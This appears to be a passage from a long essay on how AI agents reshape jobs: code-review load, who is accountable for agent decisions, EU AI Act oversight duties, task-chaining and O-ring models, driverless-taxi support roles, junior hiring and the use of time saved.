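| Contributors, by earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Reviews of others' code |
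|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core developers) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped occasional contributors to write more, and that core developers had to review the results instead of writing code themselves. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks. The rise in core developers' reviews could be due to chance (p = 0.086), although the finding that they reviewed code in about 5% more projects is firmer. The researchers estimate that each core developer did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about sixteen commits to explain the fall. Core developers also submitted no fewer pull requests, so some of them may have saved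 the same work in fewer commits.

Regression to the mean is another possible cause, as it was in the Polish colonoscopy study. It would produce the pattern seen in commits, where the change falls steadily from the least active quarter of developers to the most active. The published model doesn't remove this effect because it has no separate term for how the most active developers in the other seven languages changed. The increase in reviews is harder to explain this way, since regression to the mean would probably have reduced reviewing as well. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot. In addition, the 2021 tool completed a few lines at a time, so it was very different from today's coding agents.

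### A company that doubled its output

A later study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), measured reviewing at a mid-sized software firm where agents came to write most of the code. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

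The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated reviewers looked at rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

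| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Nearly all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

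Some changes need no comment, so approving without one isn't always careless. The firm did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, as with the second reading of Swedish mammograms. But reversals are a crude measure. They miss code that works now but will be hard to change later, and they don't show whether colleagues still learn from reading each other's work. Some developers may also have examined the code with the agent before submitting it, which these records would not include.

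Unlike in the open-source case, work did not simply move from novices to experts. Junior and senior engineers had similar gains in output, and because everyone wrote more, reviewers had more to read. He and colleagues regard the firm as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and have less to review.

### Rules in place of conversation

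A firm can tell its own engineers to slow down, but open-source maintainers receive code from strangers. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to the company. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 announcements, essays and policies about how projects and companies were responding. Of these documents, 35 mentioned reviewers who could not keep up.

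All nine documents from maintainers described a different problem: people no longer agreed on what a contributor owes a project. Preparing a change by hand used to take hours, which discouraged people who weren't serious. The maintainers of the terminal program Ghostty attributed their new policy to the loss of this "natural effort-based backpressure". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites a maintainer of the game engine Godot who called poor AI-written submissions "draining and demoralizing". In January 2026, the cURL project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

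Machine-written code is also harder to discuss. A reviewer who didn't understand a change could once ask its author, who had usually thought about it. Someone who submits an agent's work may not know why the agent chose its approach. Twenty-two of the documents mentioned that the prompts and decisions behind the code are lost. Some companies now sell tools that save the whole session alongside each change. These transcripts can give reviewers a lot more to read, and nobody in the review had tested whether they help reviewers find mistakes.

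Many projects have replaced unspoken expectations with written rules. The Linux kernel asks contributors to add a tag when AI assisted them. The Rust language project requires contributors to disclose AI use and arrange it in advance, and its reviewers may close submissions that break the rules "no questions asked". Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, and the Ladybird browser accepts code only from its maintainers.

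The documents reported adopting restrictions of this kind more often than any other response. Such restrictions quickly reduce the amount of reviewing, but someone has to write them, enforce them and hear appeals. They also remove one way newcomers used to earn trust, since project owners judged them by their visible contributions. Treude and Baltes did not draw a representative sample of projects, and 22 of their documents came from companies with something to sell, so the review is better evidence of what people have tried than of how many have tried it.

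### When the agent acts and a person answers for it

A maintainer who approves a change takes on some responsibility for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a job involves deciding who has authority over each part and who is accountable for the outcome, as well as dividing up the work.

The help desk specialist used to have the authority to unlock accounts and the responsibility for doing it properly. If they unlocked one for an impostor, they had to explain why. Now an agent unlocks accounts on its own, but it can't explain itself to an auditor or be fired, so the company still holds the specialist responsible for the account system. The specialist therefore has to find out which accounts the agent has unlocked and judge whether each unlock was right, soon enough to relock any account that should have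 stayed locked.

The mismatch between authority and responsibility creates this monitoring work even if no one assigns it. The work is easy to overlook because a task list records only who does each task, so it shows "unlock accounts" simply moving from the specialist to the agent. An analyst who records both authority and responsibility for every action can find the missing work and include it when simulating the new arrangement.

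The mismatch requires more monitoring for some actions than for others. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and how far they can undo it. If an agent drafts an email, a person has time to review it before it is sent. If the agent deletes a mailbox or sends a payment, a person who reads the log an hour later is too late to prevent the damage.

A company can remove the mismatch by giving the decision back to the specialist, who would then approve each unlocking but be interrupted often. It can also move the responsibility to the manager who chose the agent and set its limits. Dividing responsibility among several people is also risky. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which responsibility is spread so widely that workers can neither understand a decision nor contest it. The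 paper relies mainly on 8,356 scenarios generated by a language model. Forty-five workers rated a sample of these as plausible, but their ratings are not evidence of how often such cases occur.

### An official who signs automated decisions

In a hypothetical benefits office, an automated agent assesses 200 applications for housing benefit a day. One official signs the decisions and is named on every letter.

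With 200 applications in a seven-hour day, the official has 2.1 minutes for each. That is enough time to sign a decision, which is the only task on the official's list. But the official also answers for whether the decision is right, and checking that requires reading the applicant's payslips and rental agreement, which takes 12 minutes. At that rate, the official could check 35 applications a day. Checking all 200 would take 40 hours, a full day's work for nearly six people.

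Suppose 3% of the agent's decisions, or six a day, are wrong. In two minutes, the official can check whether the name and the amount look reasonable, and catches one of the six. The other five go out with the official's signature, or 1,100 wrong decisions in a working year of 220 days. If one of these ends up in court, the file will show that the official approved it. The official may have worked conscientiously all year, but the office allowed no time to judge whether the decisions were right.

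### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also creates monitoring duties of this kind for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits and many that employers use in hiring. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under the wording on activemind.legal, the people in charge of oversight must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

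Article 14 adds a more specific duty for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. According to the text on the website of DATUREX, a German data protection firm, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A manager can count these checks and assign staff to them, which is much harder to do for a duty like "remaining aware" of a bias.

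Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. The benefits office would therefore have to choose an official who meets these requirements, not whoever happened to be on duty.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

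| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the rules through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. One reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The amendment changed the timetable but left the wording of *Article 14* as the EU had adopted it.

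### Whether the overseer has any control

A serious objection to such duties is that they can let an organisation blame someone who has no real control. The benefits official is in this position. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for it, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The arrangement suits the agent's developer and the office, since both can deflect blame by pointing to the official's check and signature.

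The signature may also make other people less careful. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it. Bainbridge's objection to having people approve a computer's decisions also applies here. Warning the official about automation bias doesn't give them more time to check.

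Defenders of human oversight can reply that overseers can carry out the duty if they have enough time, the competence to disagree and the power to stop the agent. The benefits office could try this without hiring anyone. Suppose 30 of the 200 daily decisions are refusals. The official checks all 30 in full, which takes six hours, and spends the seventh hour on five approvals chosen at random. The office sends the letters about the other 165 approvals in its own name and answers for those decisions.

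This doesn't reduce the number of mistakes much. If errors are equally common in approvals and refusals, the office still makes about five wrong decisions a day. But if the full check works, these are all approvals, so the office no longer wrongly turns away people who need help with their rent. The official answers only for decisions they have examined. The random checks cover 1,100 approvals a year, enough to estimate the agent's error rate to within about one percentage point. Managers who find that rate too high can hire more officials or restrict the agent.

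The official also has to stay competent, and reading 35 complete files a day gives practice that years of signing would not. Even with a working stop button, most officials would hesitate to stop the agent on a suspicion if nobody else could process applications, because 165 people a day would join a backlog. The office therefore needs staff it can call in, or an agreed delay that applicants can tolerate.

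An employer can test whether the oversight works by slipping 20 files with known errors into the official's work each month and counting how many the official finds. If the official finds only three, the signature is a formality and the office shouldn't present it as a safeguard. This test is better than counting the decisions the official reverses, because a low count could mean either that the agent is good or that the official is inattentive.

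So a human overseer can have real control, but the employer has to pay for it. The objection is still strongest on time. Article 26 requires competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum time per decision. An office could train its official thoroughly, install a stop button and still allow only two minutes per file. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight, and for benefits decisions they can't begin until December 2027.

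## How the remaining tasks are regrouped into roles

Once the agent answers the help desk's routine questions, the specialist spends most of the week on unusual faults, monitoring, installations, and instructing and checking the agent. These tasks are what remained of the old job plus the work the agent created, and nobody designed the combination. The company could keep it, have one person instruct and check every department's agents, or give the installations to a technician and let the specialist take on network faults.

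### Why one person holds several tasks

Employers mostly hire people to do a bundle of tasks rather than paying for each task separately. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, suggests that this may be because doing a task makes a person better at related ones. A specialist who installs laptops, for example, will recognise their faults sooner. In the paper's model, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the others adds more. A company that automates two of six related tasks and sees no benefit could easily give up too early.

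Splitting work between roles also adds handoffs. Suppose the specialist spends thirteen hours a week on 26 unusual faults, and the company instead has one person diagnose them and another repair them. If each fault takes five minutes to write up and five to read, the split adds more than four hours of work a week. The second person also misses anything the first noticed but didn't write down.

Someone also has to be responsible for the combined result. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* says that radiologists detect abnormalities, check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the report. A hospital could divide these tasks among five people, but whoever signed the report would then be vouching for other people's judgements. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training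 radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI is now common in medical imaging, yet demand for radiologists has grown, partly because the population is ageing.

But responsibility doesn't require the same person to do all the work. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, separates carrying out a review from having the authority to make its decision binding. Software can check a proposed purchase against company policy while a manager keeps the authority to commit the money. If a company automates many reviews this way, its managers' roles may become mostly approvals, leaving them short of time, as the benefits official was.

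### Chains of tasks with one check at the end

Automating some tasks can change who should do the tasks next to them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that all have to be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. In what the paper calls an AI chain, AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last one. If the check fails, the AI starts the whole chain again.

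The expected human time for a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds. The paper gives a numerical example with three steps, taken here to be finding data, analysing it and drafting a report, with times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | Instructing and checking AI once | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
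| Find the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Analyse it | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI should do only the drafting, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and the person checks only the report, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The AI needs about four attempts on average, but each takes only four minutes of the person's time. The analysis therefore goes to AI even though a person does that step faster, because doing it by hand would interrupt the chain.

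This result would surprise a designer working from the Fitts list. It depends heavily on the assumptions that the final check of the report takes no longer when AI has also done the earlier steps, and that the person always recognises a failure. If the person instead overlooked one faulty report in ten, 22% of the reports they accepted would be wrong, because about three-quarters of the chain's attempts are faulty. The figure would be about 1% if the person did the first two steps correctly by hand. Adding a check straight after the analysis would raise the total to only 16.7 minutes, and mistakes may be easier to see there than in a finished report.

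The model also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which Canale's benchmark can roughly test. In the benchmark, three AI models took 300 synthetic company projects through a series of reviews, averaging between five and six per project.

| Model | Single reviews passed | Whole series passed | Whole series, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 77% | about 75% |
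| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 42% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74% | 25% | about 18% |

The last column is calculated from Canale's figures. Multiplying the probabilities gives a fairly good but slightly pessimistic estimate, perhaps because failures cluster in the same projects. The model's treatment of retries is more doubtful, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If the AI lacks a fact it needs, all of its attempts may fail.

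The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. In another of the paper's examples, two steps take 8 minutes each by hand, and AI succeeds at each 70% of the time with a 6-minute check. Two others take 6 minutes each by hand, and AI usually fails at them. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. If the 8-minute steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Two jobs with the same tasks in a different order can therefore benefit differently from the same agent.

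Demirer and colleagues compared these predictions with records of which occupational tasks people use AI for. AI tends to do consecutive steps, and it is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. Where the steps suitable for AI are scattered, it does a smaller share of the work. These findings are correlations. A language model put many of the tasks in order, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had ordered.

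### Where one job should end and the next begin

In the model, jobs are fixed in the short run, but in the long run an employer can also regroup tasks into different jobs. A broader job avoids handoffs but costs more per hour because the person needs more skills. An agent affects both the handoffs and the hourly cost.

Suppose a company has twenty hours of account work a week, for which it pays $20 an hour, and twenty hours of fault diagnosis, for which it pays $30 an hour. If different people do the two kinds of work, they spend another six hours a week passing cases back and forth, at an average of $25 an hour. Someone who can do both costs $32 an hour. An agent then reduces the account work to four hours of simple checking, so the person doing both needs less skill and costs $31 an hour.

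| Weekly cost | Two narrow roles | One broad role |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | $1,150 | $1,280 |
| After the agent takes most of the account work | $830 | $744 |
| If the agent also cuts handoffs from six hours to two | $730 | $744 |

The agent makes it worth merging the two roles, unless it also makes handoffs so easy that keeping them separate is better. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether AI will generally broaden or narrow jobs. An employer has to measure the handoffs and the cost of skills, or simulate possible groupings and compare them, as researchers have done for British civil service teams.

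### When each task multiplies the value of the others

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which one bad part can spoil the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, the value of the output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and when a machine takes one of them, the worker spends the freed time on the rest.

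Suppose a consultant has six hours for a report that needs research, analysis and writing, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant does everything, two hours per task | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| A machine does the research at quality 1; the consultant spends three hours on each other task | 1 × 3 × 3 | 9 |
| The same, with a machine of quality 2 | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
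| A machine does the research at quality 1; the employer cuts the two freed hours | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |

A machine half as good as the consultant at research still improves the report, because the consultant can concentrate on the other two tasks. Using the same machine for the analysis as well would make the report worse, since 1 × 1 × 6 is only 6. Whether to automate a task therefore depends on which other tasks the firm has already automated. In Gans and Goldfarb's full model, automating several tasks together can be worthwhile even when automating any one of them alone would not be.

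In the model, partial automation can also raise pay. An extra hour the consultant spends on one task adds 4 to the value of the report without a machine, 3 with the worse machine and 6 with the better one. The better machine therefore makes the consultant's time worth more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that analysts will overstate job losses if they simply average exposure (how much of each task current AI could perform) across a job's tasks.

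All this requires that extra time keeps improving the work, that the improvement is valuable, and that the employer leaves the freed time with the worker. The first two conditions seem reasonable for a legal argument or a product design, but not for a password reset. In the chain model, by contrast, the output either passes or fails, and the only gain is time. An employer can find out which description fits the work by giving a few people more time for a task and seeing whether the results improve.

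Workers can also use freed time to produce more. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory operator who spent 73 seconds per motor coating circuit boards, 163 soldering cables and 84 inspecting the result. A robot took over the soldering, and the researchers estimated that the operator's stage would take 160–176 seconds per motor instead of 319. Output from that stage could nearly double, but the factory would produce only about 5% more motors, because the other stages take most of the time. The robot caused little extra work, as it failed only twice in 324 operations and each repair took 47 seconds.

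### Tasks lost and tasks created

Both models take the list of tasks as given. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish between displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, in which new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. They estimated in 2019 that the two roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but that displacement was about twice as fast as reinstatement over the next thirty years.

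People often illustrate reinstatement with bank tellers. According to the newsletter *How to AI?*, cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of tellers rose for about a quarter of a century. Mobile banking later reduced the number of branches. However, most of the growth in teller jobs came from demand for more branches rather than from new tasks, and growth in demand can preserve a role without changing it.

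Better evidence of new work comes from job titles. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three colleagues compared decades of the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles and estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. New titles can exaggerate the amount of new work, though. The advertising company WPP had 55,000 titles for about 100,000 employees, according to *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026). WPP used AI to help map what people actually did, then grouped 85% of its workforce into 600 kinds of role. That made the roles easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether anyone's work changed.

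### The staff behind driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show how new roles can form from the tasks of an old one. A taxi driver steers, but also interprets confusing road closures, talks to the police, helps passengers, notices when someone leaves a door open and takes the car to be cleaned. Software now does the steering, and companies such as Waymo have divided much of the rest among remote assistants, passenger support staff, roadside crews and depot workers.

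When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can send a question and its camera views to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a route while the software keeps control of the driving. Some roadside work is much simpler. In early 2026, Waymo was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close car doors that passengers had left open, because the cars couldn't leave until the doors were shut.

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant could in theory serve 33 cars. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20, so each would have been busy about half the time and able to answer quickly. *The New York Times* reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car, so remote assistants were a small part of the support staff. Even so, Cruise may have needed fewer workers than a fleet with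 human drivers, because keeping one taxi on the road day and night takes about four full-time drivers. In early 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

These ratios depend on the cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at once, the requests piled up, and some cars stopped in the road. When people drive, every car already has someone in it to deal with a failed light. The new arrangement saves labour partly by assuming that few cars will need a person at once.

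### How airlines removed the flight engineer

On airliners, the regrouping is complete. For decades after the Second World War, large airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The engineer sat at a separate panel and managed the fuel, electrical power, hydraulics, cabin pressure and engines. American rules once required an engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds, but in the 1960s the regulator replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload.

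Manufacturers then changed the tasks so that two people could manage them. They automated much of the routine adjustment of the aircraft's systems. They also replaced banks of dials that someone had to scan with screens that alerted the pilots to faults, ranked by urgency. When Boeing redesigned the 747 for two pilots in the 1980s, it cut the number of lights, gauges and switches in the cockpit from 971 to 365. The pilots took over the remaining work, such as following the checklist after a failure.

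Pilots' unions objected that without a flight engineer, two pilots would have too much to do in an emergency. In 1981, a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that the new generation of airliners did not need a third crew member to be safe. The Boeing 767 entered service with a crew of two the following year. Removing the engineer did not stop flying from becoming much safer, but aircraft and training improved in so many ways that the accident record can't show the effect of that change alone. Pilots also gained new work, including handling the difficulties with cockpit automation that Woods and Sarter recorded.

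The designers first reduced the monitoring, then merged what was left into the pilots' roles. Dividing the old panel between the pilots without this step would probably have overloaded them. The flight engineer's role disappeared slowly, because airlines kept their engineers for as long as they flew the older aircraft. A company can switch on a software agent for every employee in a day, which leaves much less time to redesign the work around it.

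When airlines eliminated the flight engineer's position, they also lost a way for new pilots to learn. Many American airlines had used it as a new pilot's first job. The newcomer did useful routine work and spent hundreds of hours watching two experienced pilots make decisions.

### What 58 companies did

Anthropic's interviews, published in November 2026, show companies at a much earlier stage. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 American businesses, including law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies, hedge funds and start-ups. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the proportions below don't describe the economy as a whole.

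The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising the work. Some companies broadened roles so that one person could handle a whole workflow. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as code review, strategic decisions and sales judgement. The first change fits the argument about handoffs, and the second resembles the case of the consultant who concentrates on the tasks the machine can't do well. The interviews can't show whether either model explains the companies' choices, since they may have had other reasons.

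*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two described anyone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules.

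More people may have lost work than the few layoffs suggest, because layoffs don't include contractors who lose an assignment. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, says that nine companies reduced outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Many of the contractors affected work in other countries.

Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, so companies that tried AI and gave it up are missing, and managers who have bought an expensive tool have a reason to say that it works. A finding of few layoffs also suits Anthropic, which sells the tool. The reports of reduced hiring suit it less, but they too rest on managers' explanations, and managers may prefer to cite AI rather than weak sales as their reason for not hiring. The interviews are most useful as a record of how companies reorganise. We need payroll data to find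 out how common reduced hiring is.

### Who learns the work if nobody starts with the easy tasks

Employers have usually been able to get useful routine work from juniors while training them. A junior does simple tasks, makes small mistakes, gets corrected and gradually takes on harder cases. When an agent does the simple work, the employer has less use for the junior now but will still need just as much expertise later. One of the 58 companies decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question by writing those queries and defending the results.

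The clearest sign of a decline comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates tasks rather than helping people with them, and they held when the researchers excluded technology firms.

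Other studies also find less hiring of young and entry-level workers. The Australian business site Switzer describes an analysis in which young people's rate of finding jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower after the release of ChatGPT than in 2022, with no such fall for workers over 25. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that entry-level hiring was 15% lower at start-ups built around AI than at other start-ups. Juniors' share of technical hires at Anthropic has also been falling.

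There are other possible explanations. Young people may be staying in their current jobs, choosing other occupations or returning to study. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms had hired heavily just before the rise. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole firm equally, which partly addresses this objection, but not if a firm had hired too many junior programmers in particular. Start-ups built around AI also differ from others in what they make and whom they attract. The Danish comparison of chatbot users with non-users found no effect on earnings or hours, but it followed people who already had jobs, so it provides little evidence about people who weren't hired.

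AI probably explains some of the decline, though nobody has shown how much. The decline is largest where AI automates the work, and many managers give AI as a reason for hiring less. The effect on training could be serious even if total employment hardly changed, since a profession can keep its current experts for years while failing to produce new ones.

A company can estimate how many trainees it needs. Suppose it has ten specialists and one leaves each year. Training takes four years, and half of all trainees leave before finishing, after two years on average. The company has to hire two trainees a year and will have about six at any time. If the agent has left only enough simple work for two of them, the company has to pay the other four partly to learn.

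Some employers are keeping juniors but changing how they learn. Huxiu describes a law firm where AI now writes some first drafts, and junior and senior lawyers review them together. The junior hears why an expert rejects a sentence that looked fine, but this takes up the senior's time and gives the junior little practice in writing. Grainger reports that elsewhere, AI agents do the first drafts and data sorting that once filled a graduate's first year, so juniors check AI output and take charge of whole pieces of work much earlier. In the same report, the consultant Josh Bersin warns against confusing the ability to produce an answer with the judgement to evaluate it. This is a problem when checking is an entry-level task, because juniors have to find mistakes in work they have never done.

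Practice by hand avoids this problem. The help desk could send a tenth of its routine questions to a trainee. These would take the specialist a little over an hour a week to answer, and a beginner perhaps three. The trainee could compare each answer with the agent's and ask the specialist about any differences. Choosing the questions at random would give the trainee a realistic mix, though the trainee would learn to recognize particular faults faster if the specialist picked them.

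An employer that pays for such practice may lose the trainee to a competitor, so each company has a reason to let others do the training. The law limits this problem in aviation. American airlines generally can't hire pilots with fewer than 1,500 flight hours, and since the engineer's seat no longer exists, many newcomers build up those hours as flight instructors. Most office occupations have no such requirement, so an employer can stop training juniors for several years before it has trouble finding experts.

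## Where the saved time goes

The AI agent cut the help desk specialist's work from 40 hours a week to 34. If the company employs seven such specialists and each saves six hours, the total is 42 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. But each person saves only about 70 minutes a day. They could use this time in at least six ways.

| Use of the saved hours | At the help desk | Who usually decides |
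|---|---|---|
| More of the same output | Fix more faults from the queue | Managers who set targets |
| Work not worth doing before | Write a guide to the older printers | The specialist |
| Higher quality | Find the cause of a fault instead of restarting the machine | The specialist, within the time allowed per case |
| New oversight duties | Read more of the agent's answers | Managers, and sometimes regulators |
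| Fewer staff | Leave a post empty when someone resigns | Senior managers |
| Rest | Take longer breaks or go home earlier | The specialist, if nobody else claims the time |

Often nobody explicitly decides where the saved time goes. A specialist who finishes early takes the next case because it is there. An employer can even cut staff quietly, since a hiring freeze, as Neely points out, needs no announcement or consultation. *Artificial University*, a report by Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union of 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale, calls it "passive automation" when an employer gives administrative work to AI and doesn't replace people who quit or retire. The union also says Yale broke a legal duty to involve these workers in its introduction of AI. That is one side's account of a dispute, but it shows that employers and workers can disagree about who decides.

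Workers keep control of saved time most easily when their managers don't know about it. Huxiu reports that in Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, one executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. The company that used an agent to cut its planned hiring of document reviewers also hoped to double its existing reviewers' output, but had trouble persuading them to accept twice the workload. Some reviewers finished a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed up the work.

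Among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by removing tedious work, and 1% gave them more rest. These figures count uses of AI rather than hours, and people who rest in secret have good reason not to tell an interviewer. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* describes Zoom research in which workers took back about 30 minutes a day for things like errands and exercise. Zoom sells workplace software, so its figure also calls for some caution, but rest is probably more common than the 1% figure suggests.

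### The claim that every system gets stretched

David Woods expects little of the saved time to remain free. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes a "law of stretched systems", which he says many researchers had noticed before him. Under this law, "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and people will use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". This happens because organisations under pressure for performance and efficiency ask staff to do more, do it faster or do it in more complex ways.

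At the help desk, this might begin with shorter queues. Other departments notice the quick answers and start sending in problems they used to solve themselves. A manager then promises same-day repairs. After a few months the specialists are as busy as before, and the company depends on more work than they could handle if the agent failed.

Woods's main illustration is a review of the 1991 Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment was supposed to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks, but commanders used nearly every advance to demand more from them. Woods replaced the military terms with general ones and said the passage could have come from a study of health care or air traffic management. Still, commanders at war have unusually strong reasons to use every advantage, and they can order people to work harder. An office with a fixed amount of work is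 under much less pressure.

Woods's wording also makes the law hard to test, because it sets no time limit and doesn't say how to measure capacity. A defender can always reply that the stretching hasn't happened yet, or count almost any new activity as greater intensity. De Winter and Dodou's complaint about theories that are hard to prove wrong applies here.

A company could make the law testable by recording its specialists' caseload, pace, hours and spare time before the agent starts, and choosing a test period such as a year. Suppose that at the end of the year faults were still waiting in the queue, but the same seven specialists handled the same work to the same standard and still had six hours free each week. That would show that the law doesn't hold in every case, though it would take many such cases to show that stretching isn't the usual tendency.

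Cutting a post would support the law, because the six remaining specialists would have 240 hours a week for 238 hours of work, leaving the help desk as close to its limit as it was before the agent. Higher quality would also fit what Woods describes if everyone had to meet a stricter standard in the same time, but not if they took more care over each fault at a relaxed pace.

### A trial in 66 firms

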